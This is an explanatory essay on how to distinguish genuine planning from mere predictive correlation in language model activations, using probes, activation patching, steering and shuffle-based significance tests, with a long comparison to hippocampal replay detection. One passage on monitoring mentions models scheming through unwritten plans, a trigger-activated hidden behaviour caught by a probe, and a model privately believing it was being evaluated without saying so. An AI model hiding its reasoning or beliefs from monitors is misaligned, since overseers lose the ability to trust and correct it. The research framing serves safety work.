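# How to tell planning from predictive correlation in language model activations

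## Why a readable future is not yet a plan

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece from the text so far. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate lists of numbers, which researchers call activations. Researchers can often read from an activation a word that the model will write only later. If the earlier text makes that word likely, the activations will carry hints of it whether or not the model has settled on anything, so reading the word early is not enough to show that the model plans, though some take it as a sign of planning. Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem for about three decades in studying brain activity that seems to replay an animal's past routes.

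Rhyming couplets show the difficulty. In one example from *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), the prompt asks for a couplet and supplies the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright". A suitable reply would be "and hoped that dawn would end the night". Ma and Rui had models complete about 1,200 such couplets and recorded the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the last word of the second line from those activations. That word came on average eight tokens (words or pieces of words) later, and in the larger models the probe often predicted that word or a rhyme for it.

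By the time it reaches the line break, the model may have chosen *night* and will write the rest of the line towards it, or the activation there may hold only the sound of *fright*. A limited number of common words rhyme with *fright*, so anyone who knows the sound can guess *night* and fairly often be right. If the activation holds only the sound, the model could write its second line word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, call this improvisation, and they expected to find it when they began studying couplets. Ma and Rui raise the same doubt about their probes: the line break may simply gather information from the rhyme word without any later computation using it. The word *fright* is the cue here, the part of the prompt from which an observer can predict a later feature.

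### How a transformer writes a line

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens. For example, one version of Meta's Llama model splits the word "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The transformer then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers, such as the 80 layers in Llama 3 70B. An activation is the vector at one layer for one token position, or place in the text.

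Each layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately, while attention carries information from one position to another. Both add their outputs to a running sum at each position, called the residual stream. The model's final scores are therefore a sum of contributions from its components, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). This is a large part of why researchers can analyze a transformer's components separately.

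Attention matters most for the question of planning. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe it as a kind of lookup. At every position, each attention head (one of several units that work in parallel within a layer) computes a key, which indexes what the position holds, and a value, which carries the content. A later position forms a query, compares it with the stored keys, and takes in the values in proportion to how well their keys match. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 such links to earlier positions (8 heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 positions), and each link carries 128 numbers. A position can read only itself and earlier positions.

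After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Under this arrangement, the activation at the line break depends only on the prompt and the model's weights, because the second line does not exist yet. Any information a probe finds there about *night* therefore comes from the prompt, either directly or through further computation. When the model reaches the end of the couplet, it can also attend directly to *fright* and get the rhyme sound from that token. The transformer architecture does not favour either explanation.

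If the program always picks the most probable token, as it did in Ma and Rui's probing experiments, the prompt determines the whole second line. Someone with the prompt and a copy of the model could predict the last word with certainty by running the model, but this wouldn't show when the model settled on the word.

### Reading an activation and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as a later word, from activations. A linear probe computes probabilities as softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *h* is the activation, *W* is a matrix and *b* is a list of constants. The researcher fits *W* and *b* to examples with known answers, then scores the probe on held-out examples. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept a high score as evidence that the information is present, but not that the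 model uses it. The information may have no effect on later layers. The probe may also have picked up something that merely accompanies the property, as word frequency accompanies part of speech, or as the rhyme sound does in the couplet. A very flexible probe can also exploit noise.

Activation patching changes the model's computation instead of only observing it. The experimenter replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another and checks how the output changes. The technique is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, among other names (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts: "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with *Paris*, and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with *Rome*. The experimenter saves the activations from the Eiffel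 Tower run, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one activation overwritten by its saved counterpart. If the answer becomes *Paris*, that activation was enough, in that context, to carry the difference between the prompts. If the answer remains *Rome*, the information that mattered was elsewhere. For the couplet, the experimenter would copy in the line-break activation from a poem with a different rhyme and check which sound ends the second line. A change would show that the model uses what is stored at the line break, but not whether that is a word or only a sound, since the two poems differ in both.

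Steering adds a vector to an activation to push the output in a chosen direction. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) takes the mean activation near the end of first lines that rhyme with *pain*, subtracts the mean for lines that rhyme with *sick*, and multiplies the difference by 1.5. When the resulting vector was added at a single token of a new poem, the model usually continued with the new rhyme. The method is simple and needs no second poem to copy from. Its weakness, according to Barez and colleagues, is that one vector may change several features at once, or produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Successful steering therefore shows that the direction influences the output, but does not establish how the model normally produces it.

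### Comparing a score with chance

A probe's score means little until we compare it with the score we would expect if the effect were absent. A significance test makes that comparison.

Suppose a model completes eight couplets. Four of the first lines rhyme with *fright*, and the model ends the second lines of those couplets with *night*, *night*, *night* and *light*. The other four rhyme with *chain*, and the model ends with *rain*, *rain*, *rain* and *pain*. A probe at the line break predicts *night* for every *fright* couplet and *rain* for every *chain* couplet, so it is correct for six of the eight.

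We can test whether luck could explain this by shuffling the eight final words among the eight couplets while leaving the guesses in place. A shuffle rearranges the data to destroy one kind of structure and keep the rest. This one keeps the words but destroys their connection with the first lines. Across the 1,120 distinct arrangements, the average number of correct guesses is three, and only 32 arrangements match the real score of six, the highest possible. These 1,120 scores form the null distribution, the scores that the test gives when the effect is absent. The p-value is the share of them at least as high as the real score, here 32/1,120, or about 0.029. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. They thereby accept a false-positive rate of 5 percent, which means that about one in twenty cases without any effect will pass. The probe also passes,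 but with five correct guesses it would have failed, since 128 of the 1,120 arrangements do at least that well.

But this probe was built to distinguish only rhyme sounds. The shuffle broke every link between first lines and final words, including the link through sound, so the small p-value shows only that some link exists. Suppose we instead shuffle the final words within each rhyme group, so that *night* can change places with *light* but not with *rain*. Every arrangement still has three *night*s among the *fright* couplets and three *rain*s among the *chain* couplets, so every shuffled score is six, the same as the real score, and the p-value is 1.

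A probe that tracked the model's particular choice of word could get all eight couplets right. But the second shuffle has only 16 distinct arrangements, including the real one, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/16, or about 0.063. Eight couplets are therefore too few for this test to detect a real choice, however good the probe is. Even with enough couplets and a significant result, we would still need to rule out other cues, such as the topic of the first line.

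### The same problem in the hippocampus

The hippocampus is a brain region central to forming memories. Many of its neurons are place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, so a rat's place cells fire in a regular order as it runs along a track. During quiet rest and non-REM sleep, the same cells sometimes fire in the same order in brief bursts. Neuroscientists call this replay, and many think it helps turn recent experience into lasting memory.

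To identify replay, researchers decode each burst by estimating, from the firing of the cells, what path through space it would represent. No outside event prompts the burst, so there is no outside record of which path the animal was replaying, or of whether it was replaying any. *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth* (Takigawa, Huelin Gorriz and colleagues, 2024) describes how the field works around this. Researchers score how closely a burst matches the order of firing on the track, compute the same score for shuffled data, and typically accept the burst as replay if it beats 95 percent of the shuffled scores. In *Replay and representation dynamics in the hippocampus of freely flying bats*, the experimenters shuffled each candidate event 100 times by each of two methods. One method shifted the decoded positions within every time slice, and the other reordered the slices.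 An event had to reach significance under both.

The situation is partly better with language models. A researcher can check the probe's prediction against the word the model later writes. But the finished couplet would look the same whether or not the model had already selected that word at the line break. Researchers can, however, rerun a model from the same prompt and change a single activation, whereas they can't return a sleeping rat to an earlier brain state.

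### Two generators that plan nothing

A probe can predict future tokens perfectly even when there is no planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, show this with two trivial generators. One always outputs the same token, so a probe can forecast its output a hundred steps ahead from the constants *b* alone, without using the activations. The other outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. From the activation at 6, a probe can read the current number and forecast that the fifth number after it will be 16. The generator doesn't need to represent 16 in advance, because it only has to add two to the last number at each step.

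Shuffling exposes the constant generator because rearranging identical outputs changes nothing, so the shuffled scores equal the real one. With the counting generator, shuffling the later numbers among the activations makes the forecasts fail, so the probe's real score is highly significant. That result is correct, but it reflects only the arithmetic relation between the present number and the later one.

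Interventions can mislead in the same way. Suppose an experimenter copies the activation at 106 into the run at 6. The counting generator continues with 108, 110, 112, 114 and 116. The intervention has changed the fifth number, but only by changing the four before it. If the experimenter forces those four back to 8, 10, 12 and 14, the fifth is 16 again. An intervention that changes a later word may therefore have directly changed only the current step. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that decoding a future token is not enough, and that anyone who claims that a model plans has to say what an internal representation causes it to write.

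### What depends on the answer

Developers monitor their models largely by reading what the models write, including the reasoning that many produce before answering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that this may catch less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found its model Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Some newer designs go further and carry out the intermediate steps in continuous vectors, which gives up readability for efficiency. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) examines this trade-off. Hanna and Ameisen worry that a model with unwritten plans could scheme without alerting anyone who reads its output.

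The natural place to look instead is activations, which have already revealed things that the text did not contain. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to translate activations into sentences. The system revealed cases in which Claude believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated.

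How much evidence a monitor needs depends on its job. Barez and colleagues describe a model with a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. A linear probe distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, and a correlation is enough for that kind of alarm, as long as it holds in use. Someone who has to decide what a model was working towards needs more than a correlation. In the invented example, the rhyme-sound probe would indicate a plan for *night* after all four *fright* lines, including the one the model finished with *light*.

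## Stating the claim so that it can fail

Researchers use the word "planning" for at least five different claims about a language model. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support another, so researchers should first decide which claim they are testing and what result would count against it.

### Five claims and what would refute them

The weakest claim is that an observer can decode later text from an earlier activation. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) test this claim in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They trained probes on a prompt's activations to predict a property of the coming response, such as its length or the animal that will appear in a story, and they count any non-trivial accuracy as "response planning". They chose properties that the first token of the response does not settle, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting the next token. It can still succeed by using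 a cue, such as a forest setting that makes a fox more likely than a shark. The claim fails if the probe predicts new responses no better than a guess made without the activations, a test that the counting generator would pass even though it plans nothing.

A stronger claim is that the model computed the information for later use. Pre-caching means computing something at one position that is of no use there but helps at a later position. The rival explanation is that the information consists of breadcrumbs, which are features that the model computes for its present prediction and that also happen to help later ones. For example, a model may need a story's topic to choose the next word, and the same topic will still help a paragraph later. If a model whose training rewarded only the immediate prediction computed the same information just as well, that would count against pre-caching.

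Forward planning is the claim that an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. The claim fails if an experimenter erases or replaces the representation and the later word stays the same. Decodable information can fail this test. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and swapped the activations at the end of the prompt between stories, the model produced the other story's animal in fewer than 10 percent of cases. If the later word does change, the experimenter still needs to repeat the intervention with the words in between held fixed, as with the counting generator. If the later word then reverts, the representation was acting only through those words. Forward planning does not require pre-caching, because a breadcrumb can also cause a later word. The five claims are therefore only roughly in order of strength.

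The claim of backward planning is that the model also uses the representation to choose words in between that lead to the planned one. A reader who has never seen the first line of the couplet would still expect *night* after "and hoped that dawn would end the". A model planning to end on *light* should write different words before it. The claim fails if the words in between stay the same when the experimenter changes the plan, or if they change but make the newly planned word no likelier than the old words did.

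The strongest claim is that the model compares alternatives before it chooses. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, describe such a model as "branch-aware". They compressed activations into a small set of codes and estimated the mutual information between codes, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The models kept information about correct continuations that they did not write. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and a model can keep several options without comparing them. The sound of *fright* alone carries information about *night*, *light* and *sight*. If the information about unused options disappears once we account for such cues, the claim loses its support. The claim fails if changing how well one option fits never affects which one the model picks.

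Even evidence that two options compete may not show that the model compares them. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) describe a programming task in which Google's small Gemma-2-2B model, before instruction tuning, had features pointing to both a right and a wrong later token. When they suppressed the features for the wrong token, the model wrote the correct formula. Both candidates were evidently active at once, but the same thing would happen if the stronger feature simply determined the output, without the model evaluating either candidate.

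### Four definitions

Four groups have tried to turn these ideas into tests. Nainani and colleagues give the most mechanical definition. They use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks an activation into many features, few of which are active at once. Each feature has a direction, which is the vector it adds to the activation. A feature encodes a future token if multiplying its direction by the model's output matrix, which turns vectors into token scores, puts that token among the top *K*. The experimenter then subtracts a multiple of the direction at an early position and lets the model continue generating. The feature counts as planning if the next token changes, at least one token between it and the future token changes, and the future token disappears.

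Ma and Rui distinguish two concepts. A position holds a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can decode the later word substantially better there than elsewhere. It is a "causally active planning site" if replacing its activation with one from a couplet that has a different rhyme substantially redirects the output to that rhyme. The table compares this second concept with the other definitions.

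| Definition | What the representation holds | Effect on the later word | Effect on the words in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | A specific later token or concept | Causes it, at least two tokens ahead | Causes a context that fits it |
| Maar and colleagues | Properties of the later word, such as its rhyme | Contributes causally to it | Produces words that make it likelier |
| Nainani and colleagues | A direction that promotes the later token | Suppressing the direction removes the token | The next token and at least one more change |
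| Ma and Rui, causally active site | Rhyme information at one layer and position | Replacing it redirects the rhyme | No requirement |

These differences affect whether Qwen3-14B, an open model, counts as planning when it writes couplets. Maar and colleagues say it does, as do all 23 models they tested. Hanna and Ameisen find that it plans forward but not backward, so it does not meet their definition of planning. Ma and Rui could redirect its rhyme in 63 percent of trials by replacing the activations at the last word of the first line, but in only 7 percent at the line break. Taken literally, their definition makes the last word a causally active site, but they describe the model as relying on the rhyme word throughout and report a site at the line break only for Gemma-3-27B.

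Nainani and colleagues did not test Qwen3-14B, and their test's result for it might depend on *K*, the number of top tokens the experimenter accepts for each feature. According to Hanna and Ameisen, Qwen3 models represent a rhyme such as *-ayed* through separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. A whole word like *laid* might make the list for either feature only if *K* is large enough.

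Part of the disagreement over Qwen3-14B comes from how each group measures backward planning. Maar and colleagues delete the first line, remove the last word of the second, and ask the model to fill it in. They count this as evidence of backward planning if the intended rhyme appears more often than it does after lines written for other rhymes. Hanna and Ameisen instead steer the model towards a new rhyme and test whether the words it then writes lead to that rhyme better than its original words do. A model could pass the first test and fail the second, because a line may contain clues to its own rhyme without leading to that rhyme any better than the line it replaced.

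The counting generator also satisfies the definition from Maar and colleagues, if that definition is read literally, because replacing the generator's activation at 6 changes the later 16, and the numbers in between make 16 more likely. The definition from Nainani and colleagues would probably exclude it, since the activation at 6 should promote 8 rather than 16. A definition therefore has to specify what makes an activation a representation *of* the later word.

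Showing that a model plans or improvises on one task does not establish what it does on another. Nainani and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B on 60 programming tasks that it could solve. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. Their scheme includes a "can't say" class for cases in which the future token already appears in the prompt or the intervention turns the output into nonsense. This class is worth copying because labeling such cases as planning or improvisation would add errors to the counts.

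### Austin and the accountant

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent *Austin* when it reads *Texas*. If erasing this representation stops the model from writing *Austin* two tokens later, that is forward planning. Hanna and Ameisen also require backward planning, which here means that the representation must cause the model to write *is*. Forward planning alone does not show this, because the model can predict *is* without knowing the capital.

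Other definitions fit this case less neatly. Ma and Rui wrote theirs for rhymes, but if we extend it to facts, *Texas* becomes a causally active site, because replacing its activation with one from *Ohio* should turn *Austin* into *Columbus*. Nainani and colleagues would not call the *Austin* feature planning, since *is* does not change. They call a feature improvisation if it encodes a future token but fails their causal test, yet they also say that erasing an improvisation feature early leaves the future token unchanged. An early *Austin* feature meets their criterion for improvisation, but erasing it would change the future token.

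After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write *an* if the following word will be *accountant* and *a* if it will be *bookkeeper*. Hanna and Ameisen found features for *accountant* active at *is*, and erasing such features made the correct article less likely in cases that called for *an*. By their definition this is planning, though only two tokens ahead. It doesn't meet Nainani and colleagues' definition if *accountant* is a single token, because that definition requires a change in some token between the next one and the future one, and there is no token between *an* and *accountant*.

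Hanna and Ameisen consider the objection that the model has simply stored "an accountant" as one long word, so that writing *an* is no more of a plan than writing the first syllable of *accountant*. They reply with a different task. If there were five dogs and four left, the model has to write "there is 1", with *is* rather than *are*. It is much less plausible that the model has stored this phrase and the dogs as a single unit, yet they found features for *1* that promote *is* in this task too. Smaller models often computed the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so a model can have the answer available without using it to choose the verb.

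Two of their other results are evidence against a stored phrase. When the researchers supplied the wrong article, the best models still produced the expected noun 30 to 40 percent of the time. When they amplified the features for a noun in ordinary stories, the model often wrote the noun but seldom put *a* or *an* before it. If the article and noun were one unit, we would expect them to appear together more reliably.

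In the dog example, a model could choose *is* because it has worked out that the answer is singular, without representing *1* as a word to come. Maar and colleagues call this improvisation and tested for it in Gemma3 27B with questions about lost keys. On a question whose answer was 3, steering at the question mark made the model write *is* in 93 percent of cases and *1* in 58 percent. When they added *is* to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote *1*, so the change in the number did not come from the verb alone. But across the test questions, steering changed 3 to 1 in only about 9 percent of cases, so this is suggestive evidence from a few prompts. The reply makes the stored-phrase account unlikely for these sentences, but doesn't show that the model plans further ahead than the next word or two.

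### A looser or a stricter word

Maar and colleagues defend a fairly loose use of "planning" by comparing models with people. People are generally poor planners, yet they plan ahead when they speak. Finding a rhyme for the next line may take only a rough idea of where the line should end. On this view, if we say that a speaker with only the next few words in mind is planning, it would be odd not to say the same of a model whose plans are short or vague.

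Hanna and Ameisen start from the stricter idea that planning is reasoning about which actions to take, and in what order, to reach a goal. They object that in most earlier work, researchers looked inside the model for the goal but not for reasoning towards it. Their concern is partly practical. If "planning" also covered every predictable word, finding it would do little to help a developer judge the risk of scheming, in which a model works towards secret goals.

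The comparison with people justifies accepting short horizons and rough plans, but not weaker evidence, because when a speaker says "an" before "accountant", the noun has also affected the article. The stricter idea, that planning means reasoning about a sequence of steps, goes beyond the conditions that Hanna and Ameisen test. A feature for *accountant* that promotes *an* meets both of their conditions, yet nobody would describe choosing an article as reasoning about a sequence of steps. It is safer to claim forward or backward planning by name, and to keep "reasoning about steps" for evidence that a model represents several steps and how they depend on one another.

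### A template for the claim

A testable claim specifies five things. The example uses the couplet about *fright* again, with a hypothetical researcher who believes the model has chosen *night* by the line break. The percentages are invented.

| Part of the claim | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | What it stands for, and how the researcher identifies it | The word *night* as distinct from *light*: the difference between mean activations for couplets that end in each |
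| Position | Token and layer | The line break, at a layer chosen on separate couplets |
| Horizon | Which later word, and how far away | The last word of the second line, about eight tokens later |
| Rival explanation | What else could produce the same result | The activation holds only the rhyme sound, and the model picks the word at the end |
| Predicted result | What each explanation implies, with a threshold | Steering from *night* to *light* raises the share of lines ending in *light* from 20 to at least 50 percent; if only the sound is present, the share stays near 20 |

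Both words in the example rhyme with *fright*, so a change in the rhyme sound can't produce the predicted result. For a claim of backward planning, the researcher would add a prediction about the words between the first line and the last word. Given those words alone, *light* should be a more common completion for the steered lines than for the original ones.

When Maar and colleagues steered between these same two words, they could change the probability of a word by at most 20 percent in Gemma2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma3 27B, less than when they steered between rhyme sounds. They built the steering vector from first lines that strongly suggested one word or the other, so it may encode the topic of those lines as well as the word. A line about darkness will favour *night* whether or not the model has chosen it. A researcher who used their vector would have to list topic as a second rival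 explanation and predict that the effect remains when the two sets of first lines share the same topics.

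## Choosing a shuffle: what the disputes over hippocampal replay showed

Naming a rival explanation helps only if the statistical test can distinguish it from the claim, and that depends on the shuffle. With the eight invented couplets, shuffling the final words among all of them ruled out luck, but only a shuffle within each rhyme group could have ruled out the rhyme sound as the explanation. Neuroscientists studying replay have had the same difficulty. They have applied different shuffles to similar recordings, and a long dispute over whether the hippocampus can produce the sequence for a path before the animal has ever run it depends partly on which shuffle one accepts.

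### From a burst of spikes to a score

Replay detection begins with choosing candidate bursts of firing. Takigawa and colleagues recorded from five rats that ran back and forth on two new tracks, each two metres long, and rested in a separate pot before and afterwards. They looked for bursts in which the rat was nearly still and the combined firing of its cells rose more than three standard deviations above the mean. They kept those that lasted between 100 and 750 milliseconds and involved at least five place cells, which left more than 27,000 candidates. In most analyses they also required a strong sharp-wave ripple, a fast oscillation that often accompanies replay. This requirement affects the result because, in the rest after running, bursts with weak ripples looked no different from scrambled data, so including them dilutes the real events.

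The next step is to estimate which position each moment of the burst would represent. The researchers cut every burst into slices of 20 milliseconds and the tracks into bins of 10 centimetres, then applied a Bayesian decoder:

P(*x* | *n*) = *C* · P(*x*) · [∏ᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*)^*n*ᵢ] · exp(−*τ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*))

Here *x* is a position, *n*ᵢ is the number of spikes that cell *i* fired in the slice, and *τ* is the length of the slice. The place field *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the firing rate of cell *i* at *x* while the animal was running. P(*x*) is the prior probability of the position, and *C* scales the probabilities to add up to 1. The formula assumes that the cells fire independently of one another at any given position.

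Suppose cell A fires 20 times a second at the left end of a track and once a second at the right end, while cell B does the reverse. The exponential term is then the same at both ends. If the two ends start out equally likely, a single spike from A makes the left end 20 times as likely as the right, and two spikes make it 400 times as likely. A few spikes from one cell can determine the decoded position. And because *C* forces the probabilities to add up to 1, the decoder assigns a position to every slice, even if the cells are representing some other place or no place. A probe that ends in a softmax also gives probabilities for words whether or not the activation encodes a word.

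Researchers then score how much the burst resembles a path. The simplest score, the rank-order correlation, skips the decoder. It compares the order in which cells fired with the order of their fields on the track:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

If each cell contributes one spike, *n* is the number of cells and *d* is the difference between a cell's two ranks. Suppose five cells have fields in the order A, B, C, D, E and fire in the order A, C, B, D, E. B and C are each one rank out of place, so Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. A score near −1 means the cells fired in reverse order, which researchers also count as replay.

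The weighted correlation uses the decoder's full output. If *p*ᵢⱼ is the decoded probability of position *x*ᵢ in the slice at time *t*ⱼ, then

cov(*x*, *t*) = Σ *p*ᵢⱼ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*t*ⱼ − *t̄*) / Σ *p*ᵢⱼ

*r* = cov(*x*, *t*) / √(cov(*x*, *x*) · cov(*t*, *t*))

where *x̄* and *t̄* are averages with the same weights. This is an ordinary correlation between position and time, except that confident estimates count for more. The third common score comes from a line fit. The program tries straight paths at many speeds and starting points, adds up the probability within 10 centimetres of each, and keeps the best. It suits a path at constant speed and can miss one that speeds up and slows down, whereas the rank-order correlation tolerates uneven speeds and gaps.

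### What each shuffle destroys

Researchers have several ways to shuffle the data, and each tests a different explanation for a high score.

| Shuffle | What it keeps | What it destroys | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time bins: put the decoded slices of a burst in random order | Which cells fire together in a slice, and every place field | The order of the slices, and the continuity of each cell's firing across them | The decoded positions come in no particular order |
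| Place-field rotation: slide each cell's field along the track by its own random distance, wrapping round at the ends | All spike times and the shape of each field | Where the fields lie relative to one another | The burst would look just as much like a path wherever the fields lay |
| Cell identity: give each cell's spikes the place field of another cell | All spike times and the full set of fields | The link between a cell's firing and its own field | Any other assignment of these fields to these cells would do as well |
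| Spike trains: shift each cell's spikes in time by its own random amount, wrapping round within the burst | Each cell's spike count, most of its firing pattern, and its field | The timing of cells relative to one another | The cells fire at unrelated times within the burst |

These shuffles can lead to different conclusions about the same burst. In a burst of six slices, only cell A might fire in the first two, only B in the next two and only C in the last two. If their fields lie in that order along the track, the decoded positions are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, a perfect path. Reordering the slices gives 90 distinct arrangements, and only the forward and reverse paths score as well as the original, so the p-value is 2/90, or about 0.022. Reassigning the three fields gives six arrangements, two of which score as well, so the p-value is 1/3.

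The time-bin shuffle treats the six slices as six separate pieces of evidence, although there are only three cells and each kept firing once it had started. Actual detectors require more cells, and then both p-values can be small, but each cell's continued firing still lowers the p-value from the time-bin shuffle. Rejecting a shuffle shows only that the data contained some of the structure that the shuffle destroyed. The time-bin shuffle destroys both the order of the places and the persistence of each cell's firing, so we can't tell from its p-value which of them produced the result.

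### Running the tests on data without replay

Researchers can check how often a test gives false positives by running it on data in which the effect is known to be absent. Takigawa and colleagues made three scrambled copies of every candidate burst by shuffling cell identities, then ran their detector on the copies. The detector scored each burst by its weighted correlation and required it to beat 95 percent of the scores from two shuffles, one that rotated place fields and one that shuffled time bins. At this nominal 5 percent threshold, 7.5 percent of the scrambled awake bursts passed, as did 8.7 percent of the scrambled bursts from rest after running. To bring the false-positive rate down to 5 percent, the researchers had to lower the threshold to 3.2 percent for awake bursts and 2.8 percent for bursts from rest.

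Across the methods the researchers tried, the false-positive rate ranged from 2 to 18 percent. One reason is that place cells often fire several spikes in quick succession, and these are not independent observations. When the researchers entered every spike into a rank-order correlation and shuffled the spikes individually, the false-positive rate was about 17 percent. When they used only the median spike from each cell, it was about 5 percent. A finding that 15 percent of bursts are significant therefore means little until the researcher has measured how many would be significant without replay.

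Calibration also changes which method looks best. At the nominal threshold, a detector with one shuffle accepted about 50 percent of candidate bursts, and a detector with two accepted about 40 percent. When the researchers set both to a measured false-positive rate of 5 percent, the one-shuffle detector accepted 32 percent and the two-shuffle detector 35 percent. The one-shuffle detector had been accepting more false positives, and it needed a threshold of 0.7 percent to bring its measured rate to 5 percent. Among four shuffles tested singly, the time-bin shuffle performed worst after this adjustment.

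The way the data are scrambled also affects the measured false-positive rate. Takigawa and colleagues compared scrambling by shuffling cell identities, shifting spike trains, rotating place fields, and taking place fields from a different recording session. When the detector's own shuffle randomised the same dimension as the scrambled data, the measured false-positive rate was much too low. In the extreme case, a researcher makes control bursts by rotating place fields and then compares each one with further rotations. Each control burst is then just another draw from the null distribution, so it will score higher than 95 percent of the others about 5 percent of the time, however faulty the test is. Shuffling cell identities or taking fields from another session avoided most of this problem, and these two methods gave the highest estimates of the false-positive rate in most cases.

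The researchers also used the two tracks to check the real bursts. The sequence test had assigned each burst that passed to one of the tracks. For a second measure, the researchers ignored the order of the decoded positions, summed the probability on each track, and took the logarithm of the ratio. They used only cells with fields on both tracks, and expressed the result in standard deviations of a null distribution made by randomly swapping each cell's two fields. If the sequence test had found real replay, bursts assigned to track 1 should also lean towards track 1 on this measure. The average difference between the two sets of bursts was about 2 standard deviations for awake bursts and about 1 for bursts during the rest after running. For scrambled bursts it was near zero with almost every method. This is evidence that the detected bursts as a group reflect real replay, but it does not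 show that any single burst does, and two methods with equally good averages may accept different bursts.

Besides scrambling, researchers can get data without the effect by pairing recordings from different animals. Some researchers have reported that place cells replay a path at the same time as grid cells, which are neurons in the nearby entorhinal cortex that fire at many regularly spaced places. Trimper, Trettel and colleagues (2017), in *Methodological Caveats in the Detection of Coordinated Replay*, tested the methods behind such reports by matching place-cell bursts from five rats with equally long stretches of grid-cell firing from five others, so real coordination was impossible. They fitted a line to the path decoded from the place cells, laid it over the positions decoded from the grid cells, and measured how much probability fell near the line.

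With some of the methods, a significant share of these impossible pairs appeared coordinated. The most lenient procedure required a place-cell burst to beat only 80 percent of the scores from a single rotation shuffle. The grid cells did little to prevent false detections, because a session included only four to nine of them and each could fire at several places on the track. False detections fell sharply when Trimper and colleagues applied stricter rules, which included a second shuffle of spike times and a minimum of five spikes from the grid cells. Their control has an advantage over scrambled data because both halves of each pair are real recordings with all their usual irregularities.

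### The case for preplay

Preplay is the disputed finding that bursts match a path before the animal has ever run it. In *Preplay of future place cell sequences by hippocampal cellular assemblies*, Dragoi and Tonegawa (2010) recorded from mice resting at the ends of a familiar track while a barrier blocked the way to a new arm. They removed the barrier, let the mice explore, and noted the order of the place fields on the new arm. They then compared that order with the order of firing in each burst from the earlier rest. A burst counted as preplay if its correlation with the place-field order was more extreme, in either direction, than nearly all of the correlations for 200 random orders of the same cells. Of the bursts with at least four cells from the new arm, 14.2 percent passed, compared with 3.2 percent by chance.

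Of the 75 significant bursts, 54 had no significant correlation with the familiar track, and another 12 matched the new arm better. This suggests that most of the bursts were not ordinary replay, as they would be if the mice had treated the new arm as an extension of the old track. Dragoi and Tonegawa also built artificial sequences by joining half of the familiar path to a reversed half of it, in case the cells were replaying such a mixture. Of the preplay bursts, 84.4 percent did not match these sequences.

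They also removed the familiar track from the experiment. Four mice that had never been on a linear track slept in a high-walled box, from which they couldn't see the track they would soon run on. The order in which place cells fired on the first run matched 16.1 percent of the bursts, and the effect appeared in all four mice. Replay of an earlier run on a linear track cannot explain this result.

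There is also a plausible mechanism. *The content of hippocampal "replay"* points out that ripples depend largely on the internal circuitry of the hippocampus, and adds that the same connections may influence how the circuit handles a new experience. On this view, the hippocampus has a stock of ready-made sequences and assigns some of them to a new track. Dragoi and Tonegawa (2013) further supported this view by reporting that, in rats, distinct sets of sequences matched several new tracks. A general tendency of some cells to fire early would not easily produce a different match for each track.

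The 17 percent false-positive rate that Takigawa and colleagues report for a rank-order correlation on all spikes does not apply to Dragoi and Tonegawa's result, although it is close to the 14 and 16 percent of bursts they found significant. Takigawa and colleagues cite the original preplay experiment as an example of using that correlation, but their 17 percent comes from a test that shuffled individual spikes. Dragoi and Tonegawa shuffled the order of the cells, which keeps each cell's spikes together.

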